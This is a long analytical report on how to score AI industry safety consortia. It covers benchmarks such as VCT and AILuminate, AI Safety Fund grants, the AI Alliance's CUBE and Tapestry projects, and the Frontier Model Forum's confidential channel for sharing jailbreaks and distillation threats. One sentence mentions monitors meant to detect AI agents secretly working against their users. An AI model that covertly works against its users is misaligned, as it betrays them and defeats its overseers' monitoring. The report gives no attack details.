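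The Forum had a more direct part in a third evaluation, which is easy to miss because it isn't a benchmark. It coordinated and helped fund a randomised trial by Panoplia Laboratories, in which novices attempted biological work in a real laboratory. Some could use AI models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the rest had only the internet. Google DeepMind considered the preliminary results when it assessed Gemini 3 Pro. Unlike VCT, a trial like this can test whether good answers on a screen help anyone at a lab bench. It is also slow and expensive to repeat, so it doesn't fit the four checks well. A scorer could list it as a one-off study that at least one member used in a decision about a model, which may make it more valuable than a benchmark nobody uses.

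### AILuminate as a comparison

The benchmarking consortium MLCommons has released something much closer to what the Forum's founders promised. Its AILuminate benchmark tests whether chatbots give harmful answers to prompts in twelve categories, such as violent crime and self-harm. MLCommons publishes practice prompts so developers can prepare, but hides the prompts used in the official test. It runs that test itself and gives each system one of five grades, from "poor" to "excellent".

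This design solves the problem that makes VCT scores hard to compare. One body runs the test on every system, so readers don't have to work out which companies allowed search tools. However, companies have less control, and MLCommons has to keep paying for the work.

*AILuminate* (2025), the paper on version 1.0, lists contributors from NVIDIA, Meta, Google DeepMind, Qualcomm, many universities and the European Commission's AI Office. More than 100 researchers and engineers worked to fix problems that the developers had found in version 0.5, according to *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025). They kept finding more in the months after version 1.0 came out. The developers kept a list of these problems whether or not anyone had a solution, which is a good sign of maintenance that few benchmarks offer.

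AILuminate does less well on the third check, whether it is used. It isn't among the 37 references xAI lists for the public benchmarks and datasets behind its Grok 4.6 model card. The grades on MLCommons' own site are useful to buyers, but a company that reports a test in its own model card has accepted it as a fair measure, even when the result is embarrassing.

The comparison is a little unfair to the Forum, because asking a chatbot about shoplifting is less sensitive than asking it about viruses, and MLCommons exists to run benchmarks. But the Forum's founders used the words "public library", and AILuminate shows that competing companies can build at least one public safety test together.

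### The AI Alliance's benchmark wrapper

The AI Alliance promised benchmarks and evaluation standards in 2023. Its most ambitious attempt is CUBE (Common Unified Benchmark Environments), a way of packaging tests.

Benchmarks for AI agents are awkward to install. One needs a private copy of several websites, and another needs a full desktop operating system with more than 20 gigabytes of memory per agent. *CUBE* (Lacoste, Gontier and colleagues, 2026) calls the extra work an "integration tax". If ten benchmarks have to run on five testing platforms, engineers may need to write fifty connectors. A common format would reduce that to fifteen adapters, one for each benchmark and each platform.

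CUBE sets out standard commands for listing a benchmark's tasks, starting one, sending an agent's actions and returning a score. Each package must also include a few practice tasks and a scripted agent known to solve them, so anyone can check whether the installation works. This makes CUBE more testable than most of what AI consortia call standards. Comparable results still depend on the users, because researchers can swap the tools an agent uses, such as the software that controls a web browser, and two teams using the same package with different tools may get quite different scores.

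CUBE passes the first check because its code is public. The other checks need adapting. A scorer can ask whether benchmark authors outside the project package their own tests in the CUBE format, and whether rival platforms accept the packages, rather than whether two companies have run it. Lacoste and colleagues name four platforms with their own formats, including one from NVIDIA and one from Meta and Hugging Face, as well as a competing proposal for a standard. Meta co-founded the AI Alliance, so Meta's adoption of CUBE would be a strong sign of uptake.

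### What repository figures can and can't tell

Open-source projects leave a public record of their activity on GitHub, a site where many developers store their code. The figures in that record are free and tempting to use, but any of them can be misleading.

Counting every contributor from outside the founding firms can overstate outside interest in a project. CUBE's main developers would count as outsiders because they don't work for IBM or Meta. But AI Alliance's *cube-standard* release page credits changes to only five user names, and at least four of them resemble names on the CUBE paper. Three of those four people work at ServiceNow, which also employs the paper's lead author and has a seat on the board of the Alliance's association. For CUBE, "outside" should mean outside ServiceNow and the paper's other authors. By that measure, the page shows little or no outside work. One listed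 change connects CUBE to NVIDIA's platform, but a regular CUBE contributor wrote it, so it isn't evidence that NVIDIA has adopted CUBE.

Releases are easy to overcount. A copy of the page from May 2026 shows ten releases, but five have identical lists of changes because the developers released several small packages at once. The latest version of the standard was still a release candidate, the eighth for version 0.1.0. A low count can also mislead. The AI Alliance's *cube registry*, a catalogue of packaged benchmarks, had published no releases by June, but a catalogue can grow without formal releases.

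The date of a project's last activity can also mislead. Correcting a spelling mistake can make a project look active, while a finished tool may need no changes for a year. The AI Alliance had 50 repositories in spring 2026, and the ten at the top of its list had been updated within about a week of each other. Four of those ten were an events database, a glossary, a website and a website template.

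Users can also bookmark a project by giving it a star. The Alliance's guide to testing AI applications had six stars, three copies by other users and 48 open issues. A web app for building AI agents had 62 stars. Star counts don't measure how many companies use the software, since a firm can run it every day without starring it. Still, a widely adopted project would usually have more than six stars after several months.

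The most useful figure is the number of people outside the firm that started the project who have had a change accepted and come back to make a second one, because people rarely do that for software they don't use. This figure takes longer to collect.

### Project Tapestry

The Alliance launched Project Tapestry on 8 April 2026, with the AI researcher Yann LeCun as chief science adviser. It promised an open-source platform on which organisations around the world could train frontier models together (AI Alliance, 2026). Each organisation would keep its own data and share only its model's weights, which a central system would merge into a common model.

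The AI Alliance reports on its *Project Tapestry* page that the project's first milestone was complete on 1 September. BharatGen in India and Monash University in Australia took part, along with sites in Sydney and Virginia. The results are more informative than a typical announcement. When the sites merged their model weights half as often, with the same total training, the result was about a third worse. The Indian site had better hardware, finished early and merged only a couple of updates from its Australian peer. Training continued when a site lost its connection.

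The Alliance also published a finding that extra training on material from a particular culture changed how a model answered surveys about values, but had no significant effect on how it behaved in open-ended use. Consortia don't often publicize failures like this, and publishing it makes the other findings easier to believe.

Tapestry passes the first two checks if "companies" is read as "organisations", because its code is public and at least two institutions have used it. But it is still far from the goal. The project next aims to move "from two nodes to many", which suggests that no run so far has joined more than two sites. Nobody has yet released a model trained this way.

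Its roadmap is unusually good material for a promise list. The Alliance planned a first stage of agreements and demonstrations for June 2026 and marks it complete on 1 September, so it kept that promise late. A small base model, trained from scratch, is due by the end of 2026. Work towards it was to run until November, and no post listed on the AI Alliance blog up to 5 November announced its completion. The frontier-scale run is planned for summer 2027 or later and depends on computing power, data and money, so it has no fixed deadline.

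### One complete record, and who gets the credit

A scorer can bring all this together in one record per evaluation. This is how it looks for VCT:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Test | Virology Capabilities Test, 322 questions, published April 2025 |
| Made by | Researchers at SecureBio, the Center for AI Safety, the MIT Media Lab and Brazil's UFABC |
| Paid for by | AI Safety Fund, according to the Forum; other funders and shares to be confirmed |
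| Consortium's part | Support for the fund; sharing the test among labs, according to Anthropic |
| Access | By application; also by licence from SecureBio |
| Results in companies' own documents | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI, Reflection AI |
| Other results | OpenAI's GPT-5.5, run by SecureBio |
| Latest known use | November 2026 |
| Known problems | Companies use different scoring and subsets; leading models now beat the experts |
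| Checks passed | All four, but with scores that are only partly comparable |

The "paid for by" entry is cautious because the Forum and SecureBio describe the funding differently. The Forum's annual report names VCT among the evaluations that the fund supported. Mueller and Donoughe, who run SecureBio and its AI team, thank the "Foundation Model Forum", presumably the same body, for grants towards AI agents, operational security and follow-up research, but don't mention VCT. It may well be among the earlier pilots that the follow-up research built on, and grant records should show whether the fund paid for it.

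One test can be counted several times. SecureBio, the Center for AI Safety, the fund and the Forum could each truthfully list VCT in an annual report, and someone adding up the reports would count four tests instead of one. If Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI also listed it because they paid into the fund, the count would be eight.

Each output gets one row and counts once, even when several organizations share the credit, with separate columns for who made it, who paid for it and who distributed it. VCT therefore counts as one test that SecureBio and its partners produced and the Forum supported. Splitting the credit into fractions would give a false impression of precision, because nobody knows whether the Forum's share should be a tenth or a half. One row can still be evidence for several promises. VCT counts toward the Forum's promise to fund research but not its promise of a public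 library.

The same rule prevents a consortium from taking credit for the work of organizations it has ties to. AILuminate counts as one benchmark, credited to MLCommons, even though the head of MLCommons sits on the board of the AI Alliance's research lab and people from Meta and Google DeepMind, both represented on the Forum's board, helped to write it.

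## Funded research: following the money from pledge to result

Research money goes through six stages between an announcement and a result that somebody uses. A consortium can quote a figure from any stage without saying which, so a scorer should record the figure for each stage separately.

| Stage | Document that proves it | Usual error |
|---|---|---|
| Pledged | Dated announcement naming each funder and sum | Calling a foundation's money company money |
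| Received | Accounts or tax return of whoever holds the money | Counting the same money again when it moves to a new holder |
| Awarded | List of recipients with amounts | Counting an award as a payment |
| Disbursed | Grant schedule in the funder's tax return, or the recipient's accounts | Assuming the funder paid every award in full |
| Published | Paper, dataset or tool that credits the grant | Crediting the grant with work that began before it |
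| Used | Safety report, policy or study that relies on the result | Counting a citation as use |

The difference between awards and payments can be large. *May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024) reports that the Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund that supports work on AI safety, recommended $6,290,550 in grants over those eleven months and paid out $5,363,105, or 85 percent. Some funders also pay in instalments. Under the terms of Foresight Institute's *Secure AI Grant*, longer or more expensive projects may get part of their money only if they make progress.

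### Who paid into the AI Safety Fund

The AI Safety Fund, which the Frontier Model Forum announced on 25 October 2023, is the largest research fund connected with any of the three consortia. Reuters (2023) reported "initial funding commitments" of more than $10 million, so this figure belongs in the first row of the table.

Companies provided only part of the Frontier Model Forum's fund. The launch text, reposted in AI Singapore's *Frontier Model Forum updates* (2024), names as supporters Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, and the technology investors Eric Schmidt and Jaan Tallinn. The Forum's accounts of the fund do not include how much each gave, so the four companies' share could be most of the fund or a small part of it, and any claim that AI companies put in $10 million is a guess. Amazon and Meta joined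 the Forum seven months later, and the Forum does not list either as a supporter of the fund.

Directories can make this worse. Granted AI, a site that lists funding opportunities, describes the fund as "funded by Meridian Institute", but Meridian was the nonprofit that first managed the money that companies and philanthropists gave.

Britain's AI Security Institute was more open about a similar fund, the Alignment Project. It said that £27 million was available, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and announced the first 60 grantees. OpenAI's share, around $7 million, is more than half of what the AI Safety Fund started with. Amazon also funds outside research on its own. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Amazon's safety framework, which mentions research awards and joint centres with universities. This money shouldn't count towards the Forum's total, but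 it shows that the AI Safety Fund is a poor measure of what the Forum's members spend on outside research.

The size of the fund is also unclear. In its annual report of December 2025, the Frontier Model Forum called it a "$12 million initiative". The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, published earlier that month, gave the figure as "over $10 million". These can both be true, and the difference could come from interest or from the further contributions that the founders said in 2023 they expected. Without accounts for the fund, a scorer should calculate with both totals.

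### Two rounds in 25 months

| Round | Awarded | Share of $10 million | Share of $12 million | Time since launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, April 2024 | $4 million to 12 recipients | 40% | 33% | 5 months |
| Two, November 2025 | $5.2 million to 11 recipients | 52% | 43% | 25 months |
| Both | $9.2 million | 92% | 77% | |

The percentages are approximate because the Forum gives both the original total and the second round as "more than" a round number.

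The first round was fast because Meridian invited the applicants. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*, the money went to "solicited grantees" working on ways to evaluate frontier models. Inviting applicants is a sensible way to start a fund quickly, but it favours researchers the organisers already know.

For the second round, Meridian held open competitions. The AI Safety Fund's call for biosecurity proposals, *RFP* (2024), opened on 18 November 2024 and closed on 20 January 2025. Applicants then waited about ten months for the awards. Midway through the wait, Meridian announced that it was closing, which may explain much of the delay. The projects had to study frontier models, and OpenAI released GPT-5 between the deadline and the awards, so a research plan written in January might have needed substantial rewriting by November.

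Meridian had aimed to fund 8 to 10 projects in biosecurity and cybersecurity, with grants of $350,000 to $600,000. The second round's average grant was about $473,000, within that range. Whether the fund reached its target number of projects is harder to judge, because the 11 grants also cover AI agents and synthetic content. Judging by their titles, about seven projects concern biosecurity or cybersecurity, and no title mentions synthetic content. The Forum chose the 11 from more than 100 proposals. It has published only the total amount awarded, so outsiders can't tell whether one project got far more than the others.

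The fund has made 23 awards, in rounds of 12 and 11, to at most 21 organisations. According to the Forum's reports, two of the second-round recipients, SecureBio and the threat-research company Nemesys Insights, had already received grants.

### The missing $800,000

Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, wrote in the annual report that "we allocated more than $10m" through the partnership with the AI Safety Fund. The two rounds total about $9.2 million, and rounding can't explain a gap of $800,000 or more.

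The most likely explanation is that the Forum paid for a study separately. In its June 2025 *Latest from the FMF*, the Forum said it was funding a large laboratory trial with Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that works to prevent pandemics. This was the trial mentioned earlier, in which novices attempted biological work with or without AI models. The annual report refers to "direct funding to grantees" as well as to the fund. But the Forum gave the fund's email address for questions about the June update, including the trial, so its staff may not have clearly distinguished direct funding from the fund.

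The trial was expensive. Its 153 participants were paid by the hour for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Even at the Massachusetts minimum wage of $15 an hour, pay for all those sessions would come to roughly a third of a million dollars, before staff, equipment or laboratory space. But the Forum has not said how much of the trial's cost it paid, and Meserole's sentence mentions only the fund.

"Allocated" could also include Meridian's fees, or money set aside for projects the Forum had not yet chosen. The grant schedules in the Forum's tax returns should settle part of this. The trial ran from June to August 2025 and the Forum's financial year ends in June, so the payments may be split between two returns. Until someone checks the returns, $9.2 million is the figure to use for the fund's awards.

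None of these sums shows how much the recipients have been paid. In December 2025, only weeks after making the awards, the Forum said that the second group "have received more than $5 million". The money may have been paid by then, but people also say that someone has received a grant when they have only signed the agreement, so the disbursed column should stay blank for now.

### From an independent manager to the Forum

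Meridian announced in June 2025 that it would wind down, and the Forum took over the fund. If Meridian passed the unspent money to the Forum, the Forum may have to report it as revenue, so anyone adding up the two organizations' tax returns could count the same money twice.

The change also affects who decides which projects get funded. When Meridian ran the fund, it told applicants that the fund was "independent of its funders" and that holding critical views of those funders would not disqualify anyone. It also had a conflict-of-interest policy. The Forum, which awarded the second round, has a board that consists entirely of people from AI companies. Some of the projects could produce uncomfortable findings for those companies. Apollo Research, for example, is building monitors meant to detect AI agents secretly working against their users.

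There is no evidence that the Frontier Model Forum avoided awkward proposals, and the grant to Apollo suggests it did not. But the Forum described the selection only as "a rigorous review process" and did not name the reviewers. An earlier version of its *AI Safety Fund* page said that Meridian administered the fund independently. A copy from August 2026 says that the Forum manages the fund directly and makes no similar statement about independence. The Forum could address most of the concern about independence by publishing the reviewers' names and the rules for when they must stand aside.

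The Forum has not announced any awards from the remaining money in 2026. The August page lists only the two rounds, and a September copy of the Forum's news list shows nothing about the fund after the December 2025 announcement. The Forum says the rest will go to "narrowly-scoped research projects" on urgent problems. It gives no amount or date, so this promise gets a specificity grade of 1. If the fund had $12 million and has awarded $9.2 million, as much as $2.8 million could be left. If Meserole's "more than $10m" came out of the same $12 million, less than $2 million is left.

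### What the grantees have published

In April 2024 the fund promised to name the first grantees on its website that July and to make the results of their research available there. The best place to start checking whether it did is archived copies of that website, which Meridian ran. The Forum's earlier page directed readers to the site, but the August 2026 page doesn't. The Forum's reports name only two first-round recipients, so the other ten awards can't be traced through them.

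| Project | Result | Evidence of a link to the money |
|---|---|---|
| SecureBio's virology test, round one | Paper in April 2025, a year after the round began | The Forum says the fund supported it |
| Nemesys Insights' bacterial benchmark, round one | Three papers in December 2025, after 20 months; no public dataset | The Forum says the fund supported it |
| Ten other awards, round one | Not traced | The Forum's reports don't name the recipients |
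| SecureBio's tests of AI agents, round two | Possibly ABC-Bench, June 2026 | Uncertain |
| Ten other awards, round two | None traced so far | The Forum names recipients and projects |
| Trial with novices, outside the fund | Paper in February 2026 | The paper credits the Forum |

We can therefore trace two of the 23 awards to a publication with reasonable confidence. This is a minimum, since some of the unnamed grantees have probably published something. Only an acknowledgement in a paper or a list from the fund would connect their work to the money.

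Crediting ABC-Bench to SecureBio's second-round grant would be an easy mistake, and it would inflate the count. The benchmark tests whether AI agents can carry out practical biology tasks such as designing DNA fragments, which fits the grant's title well. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) thanks Sentinel Bio, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and "additional collaborator organizations". The Forum may be one of these, because SecureBio has thanked it elsewhere for funding work on AI agents. But Liu and colleagues also say that the tasks appear in Anthropic's and OpenAI's model documentation from 2025, starting with a report from May, six months before the second round. The grant can't have paid for the original tasks, though it could have paid for later work on them.

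It is too early to count the lack of other papers against the second round. Meridian's call allowed projects to last up to a year, so many will have only just finished. The Nemesys papers took 20 months from the start of their round. With the same delay, the second round's results would appear around July 2027, and a scorer should mark these projects as not yet due until then. Research with a risk of misuse can take even longer, because someone has to decide what is safe to publish.

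The trial is a quicker and better documented example. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported the results six months after the last session. The researchers asked people with little laboratory experience to attempt the main steps in making a virus, using harmless materials. Four of the 77 people with access to AI models completed the core sequence (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6 percent). The difference is far too small to show that either group did better.

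AI seemed to help with some steps. In the group with AI, 69 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 percent of the others, though the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. People with AI also tended to get further through the procedures. Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They had planned for much higher success rates, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The models it tested were from mid-2025 and are now well out of date.

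This may be the most useful research the Forum has paid for. The models had already outscored experts on written tests, including the virology test, but made little difference to whether novices could finish the work. A company that relies only on written tests could therefore overestimate the danger, at least from beginners using models of that period.

The acknowledgements also give more detail about the trial's funding than anything the Forum has published, and list the Packard Foundation as a third funder. Packard also supports the AI Safety Fund, so a list of its contributions needs separate entries for the Fund and the trial. Someone searching for the paper by the grantee's name could miss it, because Hong and most of the other authors list Active Site as their affiliation, while the trial's code and data carry the name Panoplia.

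In June 2025 the Forum said that an "independent advisory board" would review the findings before publication. Hong and colleagues report that this board authorised publication and that the Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on it. Meserole is among its ten named members. The funders had no authority over the design, but a board that includes two of them is not fully independent. Future trials could keep funders out of the decision to publish.

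The best evidence of use is still the results that companies report on the virology test. Hong and colleagues also used the test, as one of several benchmarks that helped them choose which AI models to give participants. But the Forum also funded their project, so their use of the test is little evidence of outside demand.

### Grants received and grants made

The Partnership on AI and the AI Alliance do not appear to run research funds of this kind. The Partnership made no grants in 2024. In May 2026, it announced $500,000 from Humanity AI, a group of foundations that plans to spend $500 million over five years (Partnership on AI, 2026). The money, which the Partnership called an "investment", is a grant for its own work on subjects such as jobs, media and AI agents. The grant equals about 6 percent of the Partnership's 2024 revenue.

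That $500,000 should go under revenue because the Partnership received it, but someone searching carelessly for AI research grants could list it beside the AI Safety Fund's awards. If the Partnership later passes some of it to outside researchers, that part can also go under awards, with a note that it is the same money. Packard is also a founding partner of Humanity AI, none of whose listed founders is an AI company.

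The AI Alliance has not reported any awards to outside researchers. A company that lends an engineer to an Alliance project may contribute more than it would with a small cash grant, and a scorer can record the engineer's hours if the Alliance publishes them. Those hours belong in a separate column from money because the company still decides who does the work.

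## Private information sharing: what outsiders can verify

Research money usually shows up in tax returns and papers, but a confidential warning from one AI company to another may leave no record that an outsider can find. Suppose an engineer at one member of the Dosage League discovers that a certain phrasing makes chatbots recommend lethal doses. She emails the other four members, and all of them fix the problem that week. This could be the most useful thing the League does all year, yet it wouldn't appear in a count of its publications. But if the League announced that its members "regularly share safety information", outsiders couldn't tell whether they had sent one such email or a hundred.

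The Frontier Model Forum's private channel between its members raises both problems.

### How the channel developed

In July 2023 the founders of the Frontier Model Forum assigned it to set up "trusted, secure mechanisms" for sharing safety information among companies, governments and "relevant stakeholders". Twenty months later, *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* reported that all the Forum's member firms had signed a voluntary agreement. The Forum had spent the previous year working out the agreement's scope and legal protections with members' experts and lawyers.

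During that time the Forum also worked on a smaller scale, giving briefings on lessons from members' own publications, including several jailbreaks published by Anthropic and OpenAI's threat reports, and helping to notify researchers at other firms. The Anthropic and OpenAI examples are still the most specific ones in the Forum's public accounts of its information sharing, and both involved material that the company was publishing anyway.

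The agreement covers three categories of information:

- **Vulnerabilities:** flaws in models, such as jailbreaks or training data that someone has deliberately corrupted.
- **Threats:** attempts to gain unauthorised access to models or manipulate them, including who might be responsible and how they work.
- **Capabilities of concern:** abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to develop biological weapons.

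Because the agreement is voluntary, a company can sign it and never send anything. In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* said that members had "successfully shared the covered information". It mentions collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols but gives no numbers, so outsiders can't tell whether there were three exchanges or thousands.

In its brief of 12 May 2026, the Forum described the sharing as a pilot among its six members. It listed nine permitted uses for the information they receive, all related to safety or security, such as improving safeguards, designing tests and planning for incidents.

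The Forum's claim about results also became stronger. In February it said the information had "supported firms' efforts" to make their models safer. In May it claimed an effect, saying the information had "led to concrete safety and security improvements across member firms". It gave no example of an improvement in either document.

The Forum's executive director discussed the channel again before a US House subcommittee on 4 June. Meserole (2026), in *The AI Security Landscape*, confirmed that all six members were party to the agreement. Knowingly lying to Congress is a crime, so his testimony is better evidence that the agreement exists than a web page is. But he gave no figures for its use either, and the Forum's list of publications from September has no later update on the channel.

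These documents add three promises to the list. In February the Forum said it had used shared information to develop practice documents and test datasets for prompts that could serve either harmless or harmful purposes. It aimed to say more about them "later this year", which gives it until 31 December 2026. In May it said it aimed to share more updates and lessons from the channel "over the coming months", which means by May 2027 under the generous rule. Both promises get a specificity grade of 2. The Forum also intends to try sharing with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers, but it has set no date, so that promise gets a 1.

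### Scoring the mandate

| Part of the 2023 mandate | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing among companies | Agreement signed in March 2025, eight months after the deadline | Kept late |
| Sharing with governments | In May 2026 the Forum was still planning to "explore" it | Not kept |
| Sharing with "relevant stakeholders" | Too vague to test in 2023 | Not scored |

The first verdict depends on the test in the promise list, which accepted either a signed agreement or a working channel. If the test had required proof that members regularly use the channel, the scorer would have to mark the promise "impossible to verify". Changing the test now would be unfair to the Forum, but the verdict should carry a note that it covers the agreement and not how much members share.

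Outsiders normally couldn't verify a confidential government channel either, but the Forum's own descriptions suggest that it doesn't yet run one. It writes about exploring "appropriate information sharing with government partners", which would be odd if such a channel were already running. Meserole testified that many developers have their own voluntary channels with the US government, including with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but he did not describe one run by the Forum. If an agency confirmed that it had been receiving information through the Forum, the verdict would change.

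The Forum joined the US AI Safety Institute's consortium in February 2024, but joining doesn't show that the Forum had a secure way to pass on its members' warnings.

The vague third part of the mandate has become clearer since 2023. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*, a page copied in June 2026, described the mandate as a mechanism "between industry, civil society, and government". The promise is now harder to keep because someone can check whether any civil society group takes part, and none is known to so far. The new wording goes in the promise list as an amendment.

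### What the model-copying reports show

The best outside evidence that members use the channel concerns rivals copying their models. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (6 April 2026) reported that the three companies had begun sharing information through the Forum to detect "adversarial distillation". Distillation means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. Companies often do this with their own models, but here Chinese competitors were allegedly using American models in breach of their terms of service.

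Six weeks earlier, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic had accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of fewer than 700 exchanges per account. The Forum published its own brief on the subject the same day.

Sharing information could make distillation campaigns much easier to detect. Chinese companies spread their requests across several providers and routes to avoid detection at any single point, according to NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). One American company may therefore see only part of a campaign. If another company sends it a list of suspicious accounts or a description of their behaviour, it can search its own records for matches.

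The Bloomberg report suggests that at least three of the six members use the channel for something that fits the "threats" category, but it relies on unnamed people familiar with the matter. Two days later, *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), a policy brief from the Washington research institute FDD, described the companies as having "announced plans" to share information. Counting the brief as a second, official confirmation would give too much weight to one anonymously sourced story.

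The report also reveals little about the other two categories. Copying costs all three companies money, so they have a commercial reason to help each other stop it. Telling a rival about a flaw in your own model takes more trust. Meserole argues that copying is also a safety problem, because the copy can gain the original's abilities without its safeguards. That is a good reason for the Forum to work on it, but the companies might have cooperated to stop it even if they cared only about revenue.

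It is also unclear whether the sharing has reduced copying. In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens (the chunks of text that models process) over millions of exchanges. Those totals cover activity since at least late 2024, so they can't show whether copying changed after April 2026. The number of accounts that one company closed because of another's warning would be much more useful.

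Nor does the advisory show that the Forum has a channel to government. The agencies could have received their information directly from the companies.

### Five figures that would help

The Forum could tell the public much more about the channel without describing a single jailbreak.

| Figure | How to count it |
|---|---|
| Items shared | Count each warning once, however many members receive it |
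| Share of members contributing | Members that sent at least one item, divided by all members |
| Median time to notify | Days between the sender confirming a problem and the others hearing about it |
| Fixes made | Items that led at least one recipient to change a model, safeguard or test |
| Auditor's statement | Confirmation of the other four figures by an outsider who has checked the records |

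Suppose the Dosage League reports that its members shared 40 items last year. Four of its five members contributed, the median time to notify was six days, and 12 items led to a fix. An auditor confirms this and adds that one member sent 31 of the 40. These figures show that the League's channel is active but depends heavily on one company, without revealing how to get a chatbot to recommend a lethal dose. They also show that 28 items led to no recorded change, perhaps because the recipients had already dealt with the problem.

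The number of fixes matters more than the number of items shared, because a company can easily send 50 trivial warnings to look generous. Meserole has told Congress that channels like this should focus on "signal rather than volume". If assessors agree on the Forum's new jailbreak ratings, the Forum could also report how many of the shared jailbreaks were severe. It could categorize the fixes using its list of nine permitted uses.

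The auditor would need access to confidential records, as financial auditors do. They could read a random sample of items, ask recipients what they changed as a result, and check that nobody had used the information for purposes the agreement doesn't allow. The Forum has not announced such an audit.

### What banks and pilots publish

Banks have shared confidential warnings for much longer than AI companies. They do this mainly through the Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center (FS-ISAC), which circulates intelligence about cyberattacks and fraud. According to its *2025 Year in Review* (2026), FS-ISAC has more than 5,000 member firms in 75 countries. About 5,000 people attended its events in person in 2025 and 68,000 online, and its members helped write more than 20 public documents.

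However, the review contains none of the five figures above. It gives no total for warnings shared, no proportion of members contributing and no median time to notify, although FS-ISAC says it holds calls within hours of an incident's announcement. Attendance figures show that people find the organisation worth their time, but a bank could send staff to every event and never share a warning. It would therefore be unfair to say that the Forum departs from normal practice in finance by not publishing the five figures.

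FS-ISAC publishes short, anonymous accounts of how members used its information. In one, two reports about North Koreans fraudulently seeking IT jobs helped a member identify someone who had applied for 12 positions at the firm. Outsiders can't check this story, but they can learn from it what the information was and what the member did with it. FS-ISAC also publishes its general threat level, which stayed at "guarded" throughout 2025 apart from a brief rise to "elevated" in the Americas and in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. The Forum could fairly easily publish similar accounts and a threat level of its own.

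Aviation is more open. Since 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers and other aviation workers in the United States have sent confidential reports of mistakes and hazards to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs. The system has received more than two million reports. NASA removes identifying details and puts many of the reports in a public database, so outsiders can read individual cases as well as totals. People keep reporting partly because NASA is not the regulator, and the regulator generally waives penalties for those who promptly report an unintentional violation.

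The Forum can't copy all of this. Removing a company's name from a Forum report still leaves only six candidates, whereas an unnamed pilot could be any of hundreds of thousands. A working jailbreak is also useful to anyone who reads it, unlike a report that a pilot misheard an altitude, which doesn't help anyone cause a crash. The totals are a better model for the Forum, but NASA warns that its voluntary reports don't show how common a problem is, and the same would be true of the Forum's. A rise from 40 items to 80 could mean that models had become less secure or that companies had become more willing to report problems.

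### Do the reasons for secrecy rule out totals?

Antitrust law is one reason for caution, since it limits what competitors may tell each other. Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, support a bill to stop this law from deterring legitimate work on AI security. According to the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026) from Senator Schiff's office, current law permits companies to share information about cyber threats but has no equivalent protection for AI threats. This is a good reason to have lawyers check what goes through the channel, but a weak reason to hide how many items went through, since a yearly total wouldn't reveal prices, customers or product plans. An auditor's statement that members shared only safety information might reassure a regulator.

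Information hazards are a stronger reason for keeping the items themselves private. The Forum plans to share some tools and resources that it considers too sensitive to release publicly, and a collection of working jailbreaks clearly qualifies. Most totals carry no such risk, but breaking them down too finely could create one, for example if the Forum reported a single biological warning in the same month that a member delayed a model. Publishing yearly figures without breaking down very small numbers would avoid most of this risk.

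The hardest problem is keeping companies candid. In its May brief, the Forum warned that sharing loses value quickly if companies fear penalties, lawsuits or a competitive disadvantage. Even publishing a total could create some of that fear. If the Forum reported that five of its six members had contributed, journalists would ask each company whether it was the one that hadn't, and a company's lawyers might prefer that it had never joined. The Forum could start by giving members the figures privately for a year, then publish the total number of items and fixes, and add the share of members contributing once more companies take part.

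Companies already publish totals when it suits them. Anthropic published the number of fraudulent accounts used to copy Claude, which gave attackers little help but made Anthropic look like a victim and supported its call for coordinated action. A count of flaws in a company's own models would be less flattering, so companies may resist publishing one for reasons that have little to do with security.

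## Did the consortium change anything? Evidence from older industries

A consortium can keep every promise, publish figures that an auditor has confirmed, and still make no difference, because its members may have planned to do the same work anyway. Companies that join may also differ from those that stay out. They may be richer, more exposed to criticism or already better at the job. If so, a simple comparison of members with non-members reflects those differences more than the effect of membership.

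Economists have studied this problem in older industries, where there are more companies to compare and often better public data. Several of their methods would work on AI consortia, though some only in a weakened form.

### Subtracting one change from another

The usual method is called difference-in-differences:

effect = (members' change) − (non-members' change)

Suppose a researcher asks the chatbots of the Dosage League's members and those of other companies the same 1,000 questions about drug doses. She does this a year before the League starts and again two years after, and calculates the average number of unsafe answers each time.

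| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 60 | 30 | −30 |
| Non-members | 40 | 22 | −18 |

The League prevented an estimated 12 unsafe answers per 1,000 (−30 − (−18) = −12). Someone who looked only at members would have credited it with all 30. The second test alone would have shown members doing worse than non-members, because they started out worse.

This calculation assumes that without the League, members would have improved by the same 18 answers as everyone else. Economists call this the parallel trends assumption. Nobody can observe what would have happened, but a researcher can check whether the two groups changed by similar amounts in earlier years.

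The assumption can greatly change the estimated effect. Non-members cut their unsafe answers by 45 percent. If members would have made the same percentage cut without the League, they would have reached 33 unsafe answers, and the League's estimated effect shrinks from 12 answers to 3. Both versions of the assumption are reasonable, so the researcher should choose one before seeing the results.

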